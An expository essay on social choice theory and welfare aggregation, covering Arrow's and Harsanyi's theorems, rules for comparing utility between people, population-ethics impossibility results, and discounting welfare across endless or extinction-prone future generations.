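| 1 | Buchanan, Bush, Gore, Nader |

Gore beats each rival head to head, including Bush by 51 to 49. But if we award three points for first place, two for second and one for third, Bush gets 246 points per hundred voters and Gore gets 200. Bush's supporters rank Buchanan above Gore, which lowers Gore's score. If we remove Buchanan and award two points for first place and one for second, Gore wins by 149 to 147. So the winner depends on whether Buchanan runs, even though only 1% of voters rank him first.

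Even so, independence is the least secure of Arrow's conditions. Gerry Mackie objects that it excludes voters' opinions of both Lincoln and Ralph Nader, even though Nader was on the ballot in 2000 and was relevant in any ordinary sense. Fairness can also depend on a third option. To tell whether Ann and Bob envy each other's fruit, we have to ask how each would feel if they swapped baskets. The economist Marc Fleurbaey therefore proposes a weaker condition that allows some of this information. Independence does protect elections against some kinds of manipulation, but that is a weak reason to impose it on a moral ranking of societies.

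### Why strength of preference is not enough

Sen traces the impossibility to a lack of information. Suppose a law would move money from Peter to Paul, and Peter opposes it while Paul supports it. If Peter is rich and Paul is starving, this looks like an improvement, but if Paul is the rich one, it looks much worse. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only preferences must treat the two transfers alike.

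The proof showed that under Arrow's conditions, a group that is decisive over one pair of options is decisive over every pair. Independence alone does not force this result, because it lets a rule treat different pairs differently. Sen points out that Arrow did not assume that society must use something like a vote. The features of voting follow from his conditions, except for the ban on comparing people's utilities.

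Expected-utility scales contain more information than rankings, but Sen proved in 1970 that using them does not let us escape Arrow's theorem unless we can also compare different people's utilities.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains why. We need at least three options to measure the strength of someone's preference on their own scale. For example, comparing the traveller's step from Amsterdam to Bangkok with the step from Bangkok to Cardiff involves all three cities. But independence requires a rule to rank two options using only people's utilities for those two. Suppose Ann's utilities for x and y are 90 and 10, while Bob's are 3 and 4. The zero and unit of each scale are arbitrary, so the larger gap between Ann's numbers doesn't show that her preference is stronger. We can subtract 10 from Ann's numbers and divide by 80 to get 1 and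 0, and subtract 3 from Bob's to get 0 and 1. The rule can then use only the fact that Ann prefers x and Bob prefers y. These are just rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies.

### What comparisons between people add

Comparisons between people make new rules possible, as the table shows. Each rule in the last column meets Arrow's other conditions.

| Information available | Example | Possible rule |
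|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Ann prefers x to y | Dictatorship |
| Expected-utility scales, without comparisons | Ann's gain from y to x is twice her gain from z to y | Dictatorship |
| Comparisons of levels | Ann in x is worse off than Bob in y | Rank by the worst-off person |
| Comparisons of gains | Ann gains more from x than Bob loses | Rank by total utility |

The kind of comparison we can make between people also narrows the choice of rule. If we can compare only gains, and we treat everyone alike, Roberts notes that we must rank options by total utility, except perhaps when the totals are equal. If we can compare only levels, and we treat everyone alike and give the worse off at least as much weight as the better off, we arrive at the worst-off rule. So a decision about what we can measure may settle a moral dispute that seemed to be about equality.

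Even when we can compare both levels and gains of utility between people, we cannot express some moral views. Suppose utilities of 10 and 10 for two people are exactly as good as 8 and 14, so the first person's loss of 2 offsets the second's gain of 4. If only levels and gains matter, and the common zero and unit are arbitrary, then 6 and 18 must also be exactly as good as 10 and 10. We can therefore give extra weight to the worse-off person, but we cannot increase that weight as the gap between them widens.

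The comparisons don't have to be precise. Sen thinks we can safely say that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost in total, even if we can't measure each person's loss exactly.

Grades offer a less demanding alternative that does not need numerical utilities. Each person could grade the options from excellent to terrible, and society could rank the options by their median grades. If an option's grades are excellent, good and terrible, its median is good. The median grade of one option doesn't depend on the grades of the others, so this method meets a version of independence. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem does not cover this kind of voting. But the method still needs "good" to mean roughly the same to everyone. If people may have very different standards for awarding a grade, a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies, according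 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Is there still a common good?

The political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. He was right that "what the majority wants" may not identify any option, but one ranking could still be best for a particular population.

Arrow wanted a rule that could handle every population's preferences and treat pairs of options consistently from one case to the next. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and the new ranking need not resemble the old one in any particular way. If he is right, there may be a best social ranking for the preferences people actually have, even though no rule meets Arrow's conditions for all possible preferences.

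Later economists proved similar theorems for a single set of preferences. Instead of independence, they assumed that if people's preferences between x and y have the same pattern as their preferences between z and w, society must rank both pairs the same way. This would again require us to treat taking from the rich and taking from the poor alike if the pattern of preferences were the same. The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed the assumption for that reason, and it is too implausible to support a general conclusion about the common good.

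A common good also need not be based on people's rankings. If we can compare one person's wellbeing with another's, we can rank outcomes by total wellbeing. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it meets the welfare versions of all Arrow's conditions. Harsanyi defended a similar approach, adding utilities, in 1955. Arrow had excluded such approaches because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". His theorem assumes this view, so it is not evidence for it.

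## Comparing one person's utility with another's

Sen showed that comparing utility between people makes it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. But Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) observe in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* that this work never clearly explained how to make such comparisons. Harsanyi had already tried to answer most of that question using choices between gambles.

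Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a holiday together. The table gives their utilities on expected-utility scales, with each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1.

| Holiday | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Nobody prefers C or D to B, so the real choice is between A and B.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955) published his theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves states it with three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and so does society's. The Pareto principle holds in a strong form: society is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is, and prefers one of them if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other.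 It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ,

where every weight is positive.

The holiday example shows why. Let society's utility be 0 for D, a for A and b for C. Both a and b are positive, because A and C are each better than D for one person and worse for nobody. We can find society's utility for B by comparing two lotteries. One gives an even chance of B or D. The other gives a 2.5% chance of A, a 50% chance of C and a 47.5% chance of D. Each lottery has an expected utility of 0.025 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben, so both are indifferent, and by the Pareto principle society is too. Since society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, half of B's social utility must equal 0.025a + 0.5b. B's social utility is therefore 0.05a + b, which is Ann's utility for B times a, plus Ben's times b. The same method works for any holiday.

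The theorem does not determine a and b. Holiday A is better if a is more than about 5% larger than b, and B is better otherwise. Both answers meet all of Harsanyi's conditions. Peitler and Schlag (2024) make this point in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, and Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other matters, accepts it. Requiring equal weight for everyone doesn't help by itself, because "equal weight" has no meaning until we put Ann's and Ben's utilities in the same unit.

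The conditions are also open to doubt. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether society's preferences should satisfy the expected-utility axioms. If giving a prize to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann, although the coin toss seems fairer. The Pareto principle is doubtful when people disagree about probabilities, as the two overconfident duellists did. But *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto principle still leave social utility close to a weighted sum.

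### Do the numbers measure wellbeing?

Utilitarians want to add up wellbeing. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had instead added up expected utilities. An expected-utility scale represents a ranking of lotteries, and the theorem does not guarantee that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in wellbeing.

Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing, as it was for the cautious woman who preferred one sure unit to an even chance of two. Society can give two people wellbeing of 9 and 0, or of 4 and 4. The unequal option has more total wellbeing, 9 against 8. But the utilities are 3 and 0, or 2 and 2, so with equal weights Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal option, 4 against 3. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total wellbeing would reject that ranking.

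Harsanyi replied that Sen was willing to maximise a sum of these utilities but refused to call them welfare. He described this as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen held that his own welfare numbers came from introspection, and that Harsanyi's comparisons between people had no better source.

Greaves thinks that Harsanyi can answer the objection, because the word "wellbeing" had no precise scale before decision theory. She compares this to asking whether one cubic package is twice as big as another. Everyone can tell which cube is bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to side length, face area or volume. If "twice as much wellbeing" had no precise meaning either, Harsanyi was free to give it one, and his critics are only disputing how he uses the word.

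She is right that the choice of word doesn't affect which policy the formula favours. But her defence works only if there is no other way to tell that two gains are equally good for someone. In the cautious woman's case, it at least seems to make sense to say that the second unit would be as good for her as the first.

Another defender, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, treats Harsanyi's theorem as a real argument for utilitarianism but gives less weight to preferences. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, Ng (1990) accepts that preferences can differ from welfare, which he equates with happiness, because of ignorance, weak will or concern for others. For example, a soldier who expects a happy life may still volunteer to die for his country. Where preferences and welfare differ, Ng would add up welfare, partly to avoid double counting. If Ann's utility includes all of her own welfare and half of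 Ben's, then adding her utility to Ben's welfare counts Ben's welfare one and a half times. This reply concedes a good deal to Sen and Weymark, since the numbers being added no longer come from people's actual choices between gambles.

### The scaling rule decides the outcome

Even if Ann's and Ben's numbers measure wellbeing, we still need to choose the weights. One common proposal is to scale each person's utilities so that some statistic of them equals 1. The table gives the total utilities of A and B under four such rules.

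| What we set to 1 for each person | A | B | Better holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, from worst to best | 1.00 | 1.05 | B |
| Standard deviation | 2.35 | 2.12 | A |
| Sum of utilities, with the worst at 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 | A |
| Gap between the best and the average | 1.36 | 2.07 | B |

The standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers spread around their average, is about 0.43 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. Dividing each person's numbers by their own standard deviation turns Ann's 1 into 2.35 and her 0.05 into 0.12, while Ben's 1 becomes 2. Holiday A therefore wins by 2.35 to 2.12.

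Sen mentioned the rule in the third row to show that the range rule has no special claim to be fair. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord nevertheless think that some rules are better than others. They judge rules by whether everyone has an equal say, and they tentatively favour the standard deviation. (They focus on comparisons between moral theories, which raise the same problem.) The range rule depends only on a person's extremes, so it gives more say to people like Ben, who sort the options into good ones and bad ones with nothing in between. The four holidays form six pairs. Ben has a full-strength preference in four of them, while Ann has a strong preference in only three.

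But the standard deviation depends on how we count the options. Suppose Ann and Ben could leave for A on either Monday or Tuesday, and neither of them cares which. If we list these as two holidays, the standard deviations change and B wins by 2.14 to 2.07. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight the options by their prior probabilities. They accept that everyone's utilities must then use the same probabilities, so Ann and Ben would first have to agree on how likely each holiday was.

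Listing A twice doesn't change the result under the range rule, but adding an option nobody wants can. Suppose a travel agent also offers a week in a leaking tent, which Ann rates at 0 and Ben at −1. Ben's range doubles, so we halve his numbers. His preference for B over A then counts half as much, and A wins by 1.5 to 1.05.

It is sometimes reasonable for unavailable options to affect a choice. Peitler and Schlag discuss two possible outcomes for five kindergarten children. In one, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale each child's utility to a range of 1 over these two outcomes alone, an extra toy counts as much as the cure, so the rule favors the toys by four children to one. If we also include outcomes in which the other children die, one toy becomes a tiny part of each of their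 ranges, and the rule favors the cure. Peitler and Schlag give axioms for both versions of the rule. Each set keeps one of Arrow's restrictions on relevant information and relaxes another, so the choice between the versions depends on which restriction we are more willing to relax.

People can also exploit scaling rules by lying. Under the standard-deviation rule, Ben can get B by pretending that he dislikes C as much as D. His reported utilities are then 0, 1, 0 and 0. These have a smaller standard deviation, so his 1 for B is scaled up to 2.31, and B wins by 2.43 to 2.35. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on these methods, every scaling rule that respects the Pareto principle and has no dictator is open to lying.

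The weights could instead come from people's concern for one another. In *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Mori (2026) proposes setting society's ratio of weights between two people to the geometric mean of everyone's ratios. If Ann gives herself four times as much weight as Ben, and Ben weights them equally, society's ratio is √(4 × 1) = 2. Ann then counts twice as much as Ben and gets holiday A, so she gains by being more selfish. This matters less in a large society, where one person's ratio barely changes the mean.

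None of these rules measures whether Ann would gain more from A than Ben would from B. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that a planner who uses one of them imposes a common scale. An equal say may settle a disagreement fairly, but the holiday could still go to the person who would enjoy it less.

### Can we look into other minds?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no one can see into another person's mind, so comparisons of utility between people have no scientific basis. Most economists came to agree with him. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2024) answers with an extreme case. Most people would accept that your preference for an ant bite over being thrown into boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as Ng's preference for avoiding an ant bite. If we could know nothing about the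 strength of other people's feelings, we couldn't accept even that. Robbins's position is therefore too strong, but his objection still applies to finer comparisons, such as the one in the holiday example. To choose between A and B, we have to know whether Ann's weight is more than 5% larger than Ben's, and common sense is not that precise.

We could look for a unit outside both minds. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, call utilities comparable if some change adds the same amount to everybody's. For Ann and Ben, the change could be a small shift of probability from D to B, which both would welcome. On the original scales, it raises Ben's utility 20 times as much as Ann's. To make the two gains equal, we multiply Ann's numbers by 20, and A wins by 20 to 2. But we could also use a shift from D to an even mixture of A and C. This raises both people's utilities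 equally on the original scales, so we keep the original numbers and B wins by 1.05 to 1.

Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who uses a common unit and otherwise follows Arrow's axioms must add up utilities. They also find that when people's preferences over lotteries vary enough, the only utilities that share a unit are suitably scaled expected utilities, their logarithms and certain combinations of the two. This result is a reason to use Harsanyi's scales, but they do not claim that the units measure what anyone feels, and they accept that choosing between units takes further economic or moral judgement.

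### Changing places

Harsanyi thought that we compare utilities by imagining ourselves in other people's positions. His encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) begins with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. The giver must imagine being at the concert with each friend's tastes, education and experience rather than their own. Harsanyi writes the resulting utility as V(A, R), where A is a person's position and R lists the characteristics that shape their tastes. V is the same for everyone because it represents the psychological laws that determine how people with given characteristics respond to given positions.

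He used a similar idea in a second argument for utilitarianism, in which an impartial observer has an equal chance of becoming each member of society. If the only members are Ann and Ben, the observer's expected utility is half of Ann's plus half of Ben's, so the observer prefers whichever holiday has the higher total. But the observer must already have a single scale for comparing being Ann on holiday A with being Ben on holiday B, and the equal chances don't provide one.

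People may also arrive at different scales. Broome's formula for comfort and excitement applied to everybody, as V does, but the academic and the financial adviser in his example still disagreed about whose life was better. Even observers who share a scale may differ. The philosopher John Rawls, who also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, concluded that they would protect the worst-off position. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports that critics have asked how anyone could know that all free and rational people would accept either Harsanyi's principle or Rawls's.

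Harsanyi admitted that we often make mistakes when we compare people's utilities, especially with people from other cultures, but denied that this makes comparisons meaningless. He thought comparisons may fail altogether in some cases, such as when a group claims to get great enjoyment from an obscure kind of abstract art that you don't enjoy. You may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought that few important decisions depend on such cases.

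### Counting noticeable differences

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice is the same size for everyone. Ng uses this increase as a unit of utility. Someone may prefer 2 spoons of sugar in their coffee to 1.5, but cannot taste the difference between 2 and 1.9999.

Edgeworth called his proposal a first principle that nobody could prove. Ng derives it from the axiom that society should prefer x to y if at least half the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. People who can't notice a difference have no preference, so a noticeable gain for half the population outweighs an unnoticeable loss for the other half. At the borderline, where the gains and losses are both one just-noticeable step, society is indifferent. The table applies this twice to a society of four people.

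| Change | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From x to y | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From y to z | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total, from x to z | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Society is indifferent to each change, so it is indifferent between x and z. These differ only in that person 1 has gained two steps and person 4 has lost two. We can choose any two people for these roles, so only the total number of steps matters, and everyone's steps have equal weight.

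This would settle Harsanyi's weights if noticing more differences meant gaining more. But a trained taster may notice 20 grades between bitter coffee and perfect coffee while a friend notices five, without caring more about coffee. Ng's rule would give the taster's improvement four times the weight of the friend's. Although the majority axiom mentions only preferences, it assumes that a barely noticeable gain matters equally for everyone.

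### Does belonging to one species help?

Some philosophers hope that biology can supply the missing scale for comparing preferences. Human livers work similarly because we share ancestors and because natural selection favours livers that work well. If the same is true of the systems we use to evaluate things, my strong preference should be about as strong as yours. Our scales could be alike even if we wanted different things.

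In *Intraspecific economics*, Schulz (2025) argues that belonging to the same species is not enough to make people's utilities comparable. Similar traits can still vary a lot. Sugar maple leaves, for example, are mostly between three and six inches across, so one ordinary leaf may be twice as wide as another. Selection can also favour several forms of a trait, as with Tibetan highlanders, who produce haemoglobin differently from other people. Above all, people learn much of what they want, and perhaps how intensely to want it, from their culture.

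Schulz accepts that a person's utility scale may make no difference to their behaviour. If so, natural selection cannot directly favour one scale over another, because animals that differed only in their utility scales would make the same choices and leave the same number of young.

Schulz thinks culture can get round this. A story may teach people both how to farm and how much grief or joy to feel. If the farming advice is good, the story spreads, and so does its emotional lesson. In his computer model, ten families settle an area, each with a random farming method and a random utility scale, both numbered from 1 to 100. The family with the best farming method creates a founding myth that includes its own utility scale. Better farmers are more likely to have children, and each generation moves towards the myth as it grows up. In one run, the society's scales ended up between 70 and 80, and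 in another between 25 and 35, although the scales had no effect on anyone's success.

The model makes it easier to see how two members of one culture could have similar scales. But it assumes that people move towards the myth's scale, so it is no evidence that real people do. Real people may learn only how to express their feelings, as Schulz acknowledges. He concludes that comparisons are probably possible sometimes, and harder across cultures. A universal utility function would need comparisons across cultures, because it would have to cover societies that learned different scales from their stories.

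### Utility monsters and adaptive preferences

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, who gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Scaling rules prevent this by limiting how much one person's preferences can count, but they apply the same limit to a patient in agony. If one patient needs pain relief and another would like a softer pillow, scaling each patient's utilities to a range of 1 over those two options gives both requests equal weight. Including worse outcomes, as with the kindergarten children, would help the patient in pain, but it could also give more weight to a monster whose demands were just as extreme.

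Adaptive preferences are wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. Suppose Ann rates holiday B at 0.05 because nobody like her has ever been able to go there, but would rate it at 0.5 if she had more experience. With the higher rating, B would win easily under both the range rule and the standard-deviation rule. A scaling rule can't correct the mistake because it uses her current utilities.

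Schulz points out that companies and governments could also shape how satisfied people are, for instance to sell more products or keep voters content. Counting happiness instead of preferences, as Ng recommends, would not solve the problem, because people can become content with very little. If Ann has, we would have to ask how she would feel if she had grown up with better options, and her present feelings may be a poor guide to that.

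## Future people and endless futures

Even if we had solved all these problems and could compare everyone's welfare exactly, we would still have to decide whose welfare to add up. Ann and Ben exist whichever holiday they take, but many policies affect how many people will ever live.

In one possible future, 1 billion people have welfare 100. In another, 200 billion people have welfare 1. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, so lives in the second future are barely worth living. The total view adds up everyone's welfare, and the average view divides that total by the number of people. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, here 5, from each person's welfare before adding.

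| View | 1 billion people at 100 | 200 billion people at 1 | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 billion | 200 billion | Second |
| Average | 100 | 1 | First |
| Critical level of 5 | 95 billion | −800 billion | First |

The three views rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, because dividing the totals by the same number or subtracting the same amount from each doesn't change their order.

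The zero of an expected-utility scale is arbitrary, which didn't matter while the population was fixed. But if we subtract 1 from everyone's welfare here, the first future is better on the total view, by 99 billion to 0. The total view therefore requires a meaningful zero.

Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, derive a zero point from a social planner's preferences. Their planner ranks populations by how many people are in each position, such as a level of income and health. If the ranking is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions, it must be equivalent to adding up a score for each person's position and comparing the totals. A position scores zero if adding someone in that position to the population makes no difference to the planner.

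One of the two conditions is that adding the same people to both populations never changes which is better. The average view violates this condition. It ranks one person at 100 above two people at 99, but adding 100 people at 0 to each population changes the averages to about 0.99 and 1.94, which reverses the ranking. The other condition implies that enough small gains can outweigh any loss. For example, raising enough people's monthly incomes from $1,000 to $1,100 would make up for a death. Rusonik and Gilboa think this condition is less objectionable when extreme outcomes are excluded, and they don't present their theorem as an argument for utilitarianism.

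### Repugnant and sadistic conclusions

On the total view, any population with excellent lives is worse than some larger population whose lives are all barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes a worse version, the very repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population can also contain any number of terrible lives. For example, 1 billion people at welfare −100 and 300 billion at welfare 1 have a total welfare of 200 billion, twice that of 1 billion people at welfare 100.

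The average view avoids both results but leads to the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with terrible lives can be better than adding people with good ones. If there are 1 billion people at 100, adding another billion at 50 lowers the average to 75. Adding 10 million people at −100 lowers it only to about 98, so adding the people with terrible lives is better on the average view.

The critical-level view, developed in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999), has the same problem. With a critical level of 5, adding 1 billion people at 1 lowers the score by 4 billion, while adding 10 million people at −100 lowers it by only 1.05 billion. The view also has a milder repugnant conclusion, since 1,000 billion people at 5.1 score higher than 1 billion people at 100. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) proves that, under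 a few other conditions, a strong ban on sadistic conclusions leads to this milder conclusion. The milder conclusion may be tolerable if the critical level is high enough that a life just above it is decent.

Hammond's argument for the total view extends Harsanyi's impartial observer. Harsanyi's observer is certain to be someone, whereas Hammond's may turn out to be a person who never exists, an outcome with a utility of 0. Suppose there are 1,000 billion possible people. The first future gives the observer a 0.1% chance of a life at 100, with an expected utility of 0.1. The second gives a 20% chance of a life at 1, with an expected utility of 0.2, so the observer prefers the second. This observer always prefers the higher total. But the argument treats never existing as an outcome that can happen to someone, and anyone who finds that odd has little reason to accept the argument.

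Chichilnisky and colleagues answer the repugnant conclusion by choosing the zero of utility carefully. They give a life negative utility if an impartial spectator would prefer that nobody had to live it. If lives with utility 1 seem too miserable to add, we have set the zero too low. This works, but if the spectator rejects some lives that are good for the people who live them, the new zero is in effect a critical level, and the sadistic conclusion returns.

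### An impossibility theorem for populations

Perhaps a cleverer formula could avoid all these results. Arrhenius has proved several theorems that make this unlikely. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, which applies the theorems to AI systems, gives the simplest of them. It shows that no complete and transitive ranking of populations meets these four conditions:

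- **Quality.** Some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality aversion.** Take any well-off group and two lower levels of welfare. If enough other people live at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone to live at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
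- **Dominance addition.** Adding people with positive welfare while making everyone else better off does not make things worse.

To see why they conflict, suppose that 1 billion people with welfare of 100 are the kind of population the quality condition describes, that welfare of 3 is still very low, and that 199 billion people are enough for inequality aversion to apply.

| Population | Comparison with the one above | Condition |
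|---|---|---|
| 1 billion at 100 | | |
| 1 billion at 101 and 199 billion at 1 | At least as good | Dominance addition |
| 200 billion at 2 | At least as good | Inequality aversion |
| 200 billion at 3 | Better | Egalitarian dominance |

By transitivity, the last population is better than the first. But under the quality condition, the first is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. If we need more than 199 billion people, we can increase the number and the argument still works.

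Dominance addition is the easiest condition to reject. Someone who thinks that extra lives at welfare level 1 make the world worse has no reason to think that one more unit of welfare for everyone else must make up for it. In his 2011 theorem, Arrhenius therefore replaces it with the weaker condition that, for some number of bad lives, adding them is never better than adding people with positive welfare. He also weakens the quality condition, so that accepting the repugnant conclusion is no longer enough to escape the theorem. The new version rules out the very repugnant conclusion, which the total view implies.

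This theorem keeps egalitarian dominance and adds two conditions about trade-offs. The first is that lifting enough badly-off people nearly to the level of the best-off person can outweigh a slight loss for that person. The second is that raising enough people from very low to very high welfare can outweigh a slight loss for any one person, including someone who is suffering. Knutsson rejects the second kind of trade-off because he thinks it immoral to make happy people happier if someone else suffers for it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to his view, but his view implies that no benefit to already happy people, however many, could justify making one unhappy person slightly worse off.

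The theorems may matter less in practice. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears suggest that, given the facts about climate change, all the rival views might recommend the same policy. That would help a government choose a climate policy, but a universal utility function also has to rank the other possible futures.

### When the generations never end

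So far, each population has been finite. If there are infinitely many generations, adding up welfare often fails to rank futures. For example, welfare of 1 in every generation and welfare of 2 in every generation both have infinite totals. We could still hope for a ranking that satisfies two simple principles. Under the Pareto principle, in the strong form that Harsanyi used, one future is better than another if it is at least as good for every generation and better for at least one. Impartiality means that it makes no difference which generation has which level of welfare.

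These principles contradict each other. Suppose that welfare alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and compare this with a rearrangement of the same numbers:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Rearranged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

To get the second row, we move generation 3's welfare to generation 2, generation 5's to generation 3, generation 7's to generation 5, and so on. Each 0 moves two places to the right. No number disappears, because there is always another 1 further along. Impartiality implies that the two futures are equally good. But the second is better for generation 2 and the same for everyone else, so the Pareto principle implies that the second is better.

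The usual response is to restrict impartiality to rearrangements in which only finitely many generations change places, which removes the contradiction. A future and its rearrangement are then identical after some generation and have the same total up to that point, so one can't be better for some generation without being worse for another.

But in 1965 the economist Peter Diamond proved that a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies both this weaker impartiality and the Pareto principle can't be continuous, so arbitrarily small changes in welfare can overturn some of its judgements. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no utility function, continuous or not, can represent such a ranking, although a utility function always exists for a finite list of options. A universal utility function for all endless futures must therefore violate either the Pareto principle or even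 this weak form of impartiality.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that rankings of this kind exist. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume they can pick one item from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable, even under a weaker Pareto principle that applies only when every generation gains. Nobody can prove that such a ranking exists using only the axioms that suffice for almost all of economics, and nobody can describe one explicitly. Luc Lauwers reached a similar result by a different method.

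Zame also claimed that such a ranking would rank the two futures equally in almost all pairs. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction with the same title, disprove this by showing that some of these rankings place one future strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame's other results stand. A planner could therefore know that an impartial ranking exists and that it strictly orders almost every pair of futures, but still be unable to find out which future it ranks higher.

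We can write down a rule for ranking endless futures if we accept that it will leave some pairs unranked. One such rule, the overtaking criterion, ranks one future above another if its running total of welfare eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. But suppose welfare in successive generations is 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … in one future and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … in the other. The running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, … and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, …, so the lead changes with every generation and the criterion ranks neither future above the other.

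### Discounting the future

Most economists avoid these difficulties by giving later welfare less weight. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a life that starts in 35 years counts half as much as an identical life that starts today. If welfare has upper and lower limits and the population doesn't grow too fast, the discounted total is finite.

The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Arrow accepted it, partly because of an argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Suppose people alive today can give up 1 unit of welfare to add 0.01 units in every future year. If all years count equally and there is no last year, the gain is infinite. The same is true of every further unit, so they should sacrifice almost everything they have.

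Discounting prevents this, but it leads to what Chichilnisky calls a dictatorship of the present. If one future has a higher discounted total than another, there is a date after which nothing that happens to anyone could reverse that ranking. Judging futures only by the level of welfare in the very long run has the opposite flaw, because it gives no weight to people alive now or in any finite number of generations after them.

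### Weighting people by their chance of existing

Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that the conflict arises from assuming that humanity will last forever. If extinction is possible every year, we can give each future person's welfare a weight equal to the probability that they will exist. Let hₜ be the risk of extinction in year t, if humanity has survived until then. The chance of surviving through year t is

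πₜ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ).

If Wₜ is the total welfare of everyone who would be born in year t, expected total welfare is

W = π₁W₁ + π₂W₂ + π₃W₃ + …

Under this rule, called extinction discounting, a constant risk of 0.1% a year gives a weight after 100 years of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. With a risk of 1% a year, the weight is about 0.37. The rule looks like ordinary discounting but has a different justification. Someone who would be born in 100 years gets a weight of 0.905 only because there is a 9.5% chance that they will never exist. If they do exist, their welfare counts as much as anyone's.

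The sum is finite if each person's welfare lies between fixed limits and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. If everyone's welfare is between −100 and 100, the absolute value of W is at most 100 times the expected number of people. With 100 million births a year, the expected number of people is about 100 billion if the annual extinction risk is 0.1%, and about 10 billion if it is 1%.

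The second condition fails if births grow by 1% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is only 0.1%, because the expected number of people is then infinite. Chichilnisky and colleagues find the condition plausible because they expect the population to stabilise, and because asteroids, supervolcanoes and the ageing of the sun make eventual extinction practically certain. But certain extinction isn't enough, even with a stable population. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving t years is then 1/(t + 1), which falls to zero, yet the expected number of future years is infinite. So the condition also requires that the yearly risk not fall too quickly.

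If there is some chance that humanity never goes extinct, the old problem returns with that probability. Chichilnisky and colleagues suggest adding a term for welfare in the very long run, weighted by the chance that humanity lasts forever. The term also avoids a dictatorship of the present, though they find it less objectionable for the present to dominate when distant generations may never exist.

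The economist James Mirrlees proposed discounting for extinction in 1967. Its best-known use is in the Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. The review held that uncertainty about whether future generations will exist is the only sound ethical reason to give their welfare less weight. Stern therefore recommends a discount rate close to zero for welfare. The rate for money can be higher, because an extra dollar does less good for people who are richer than we are. If climate change makes future people poorer than we are, an extra dollar does more good for them, which lowers the rate for money.

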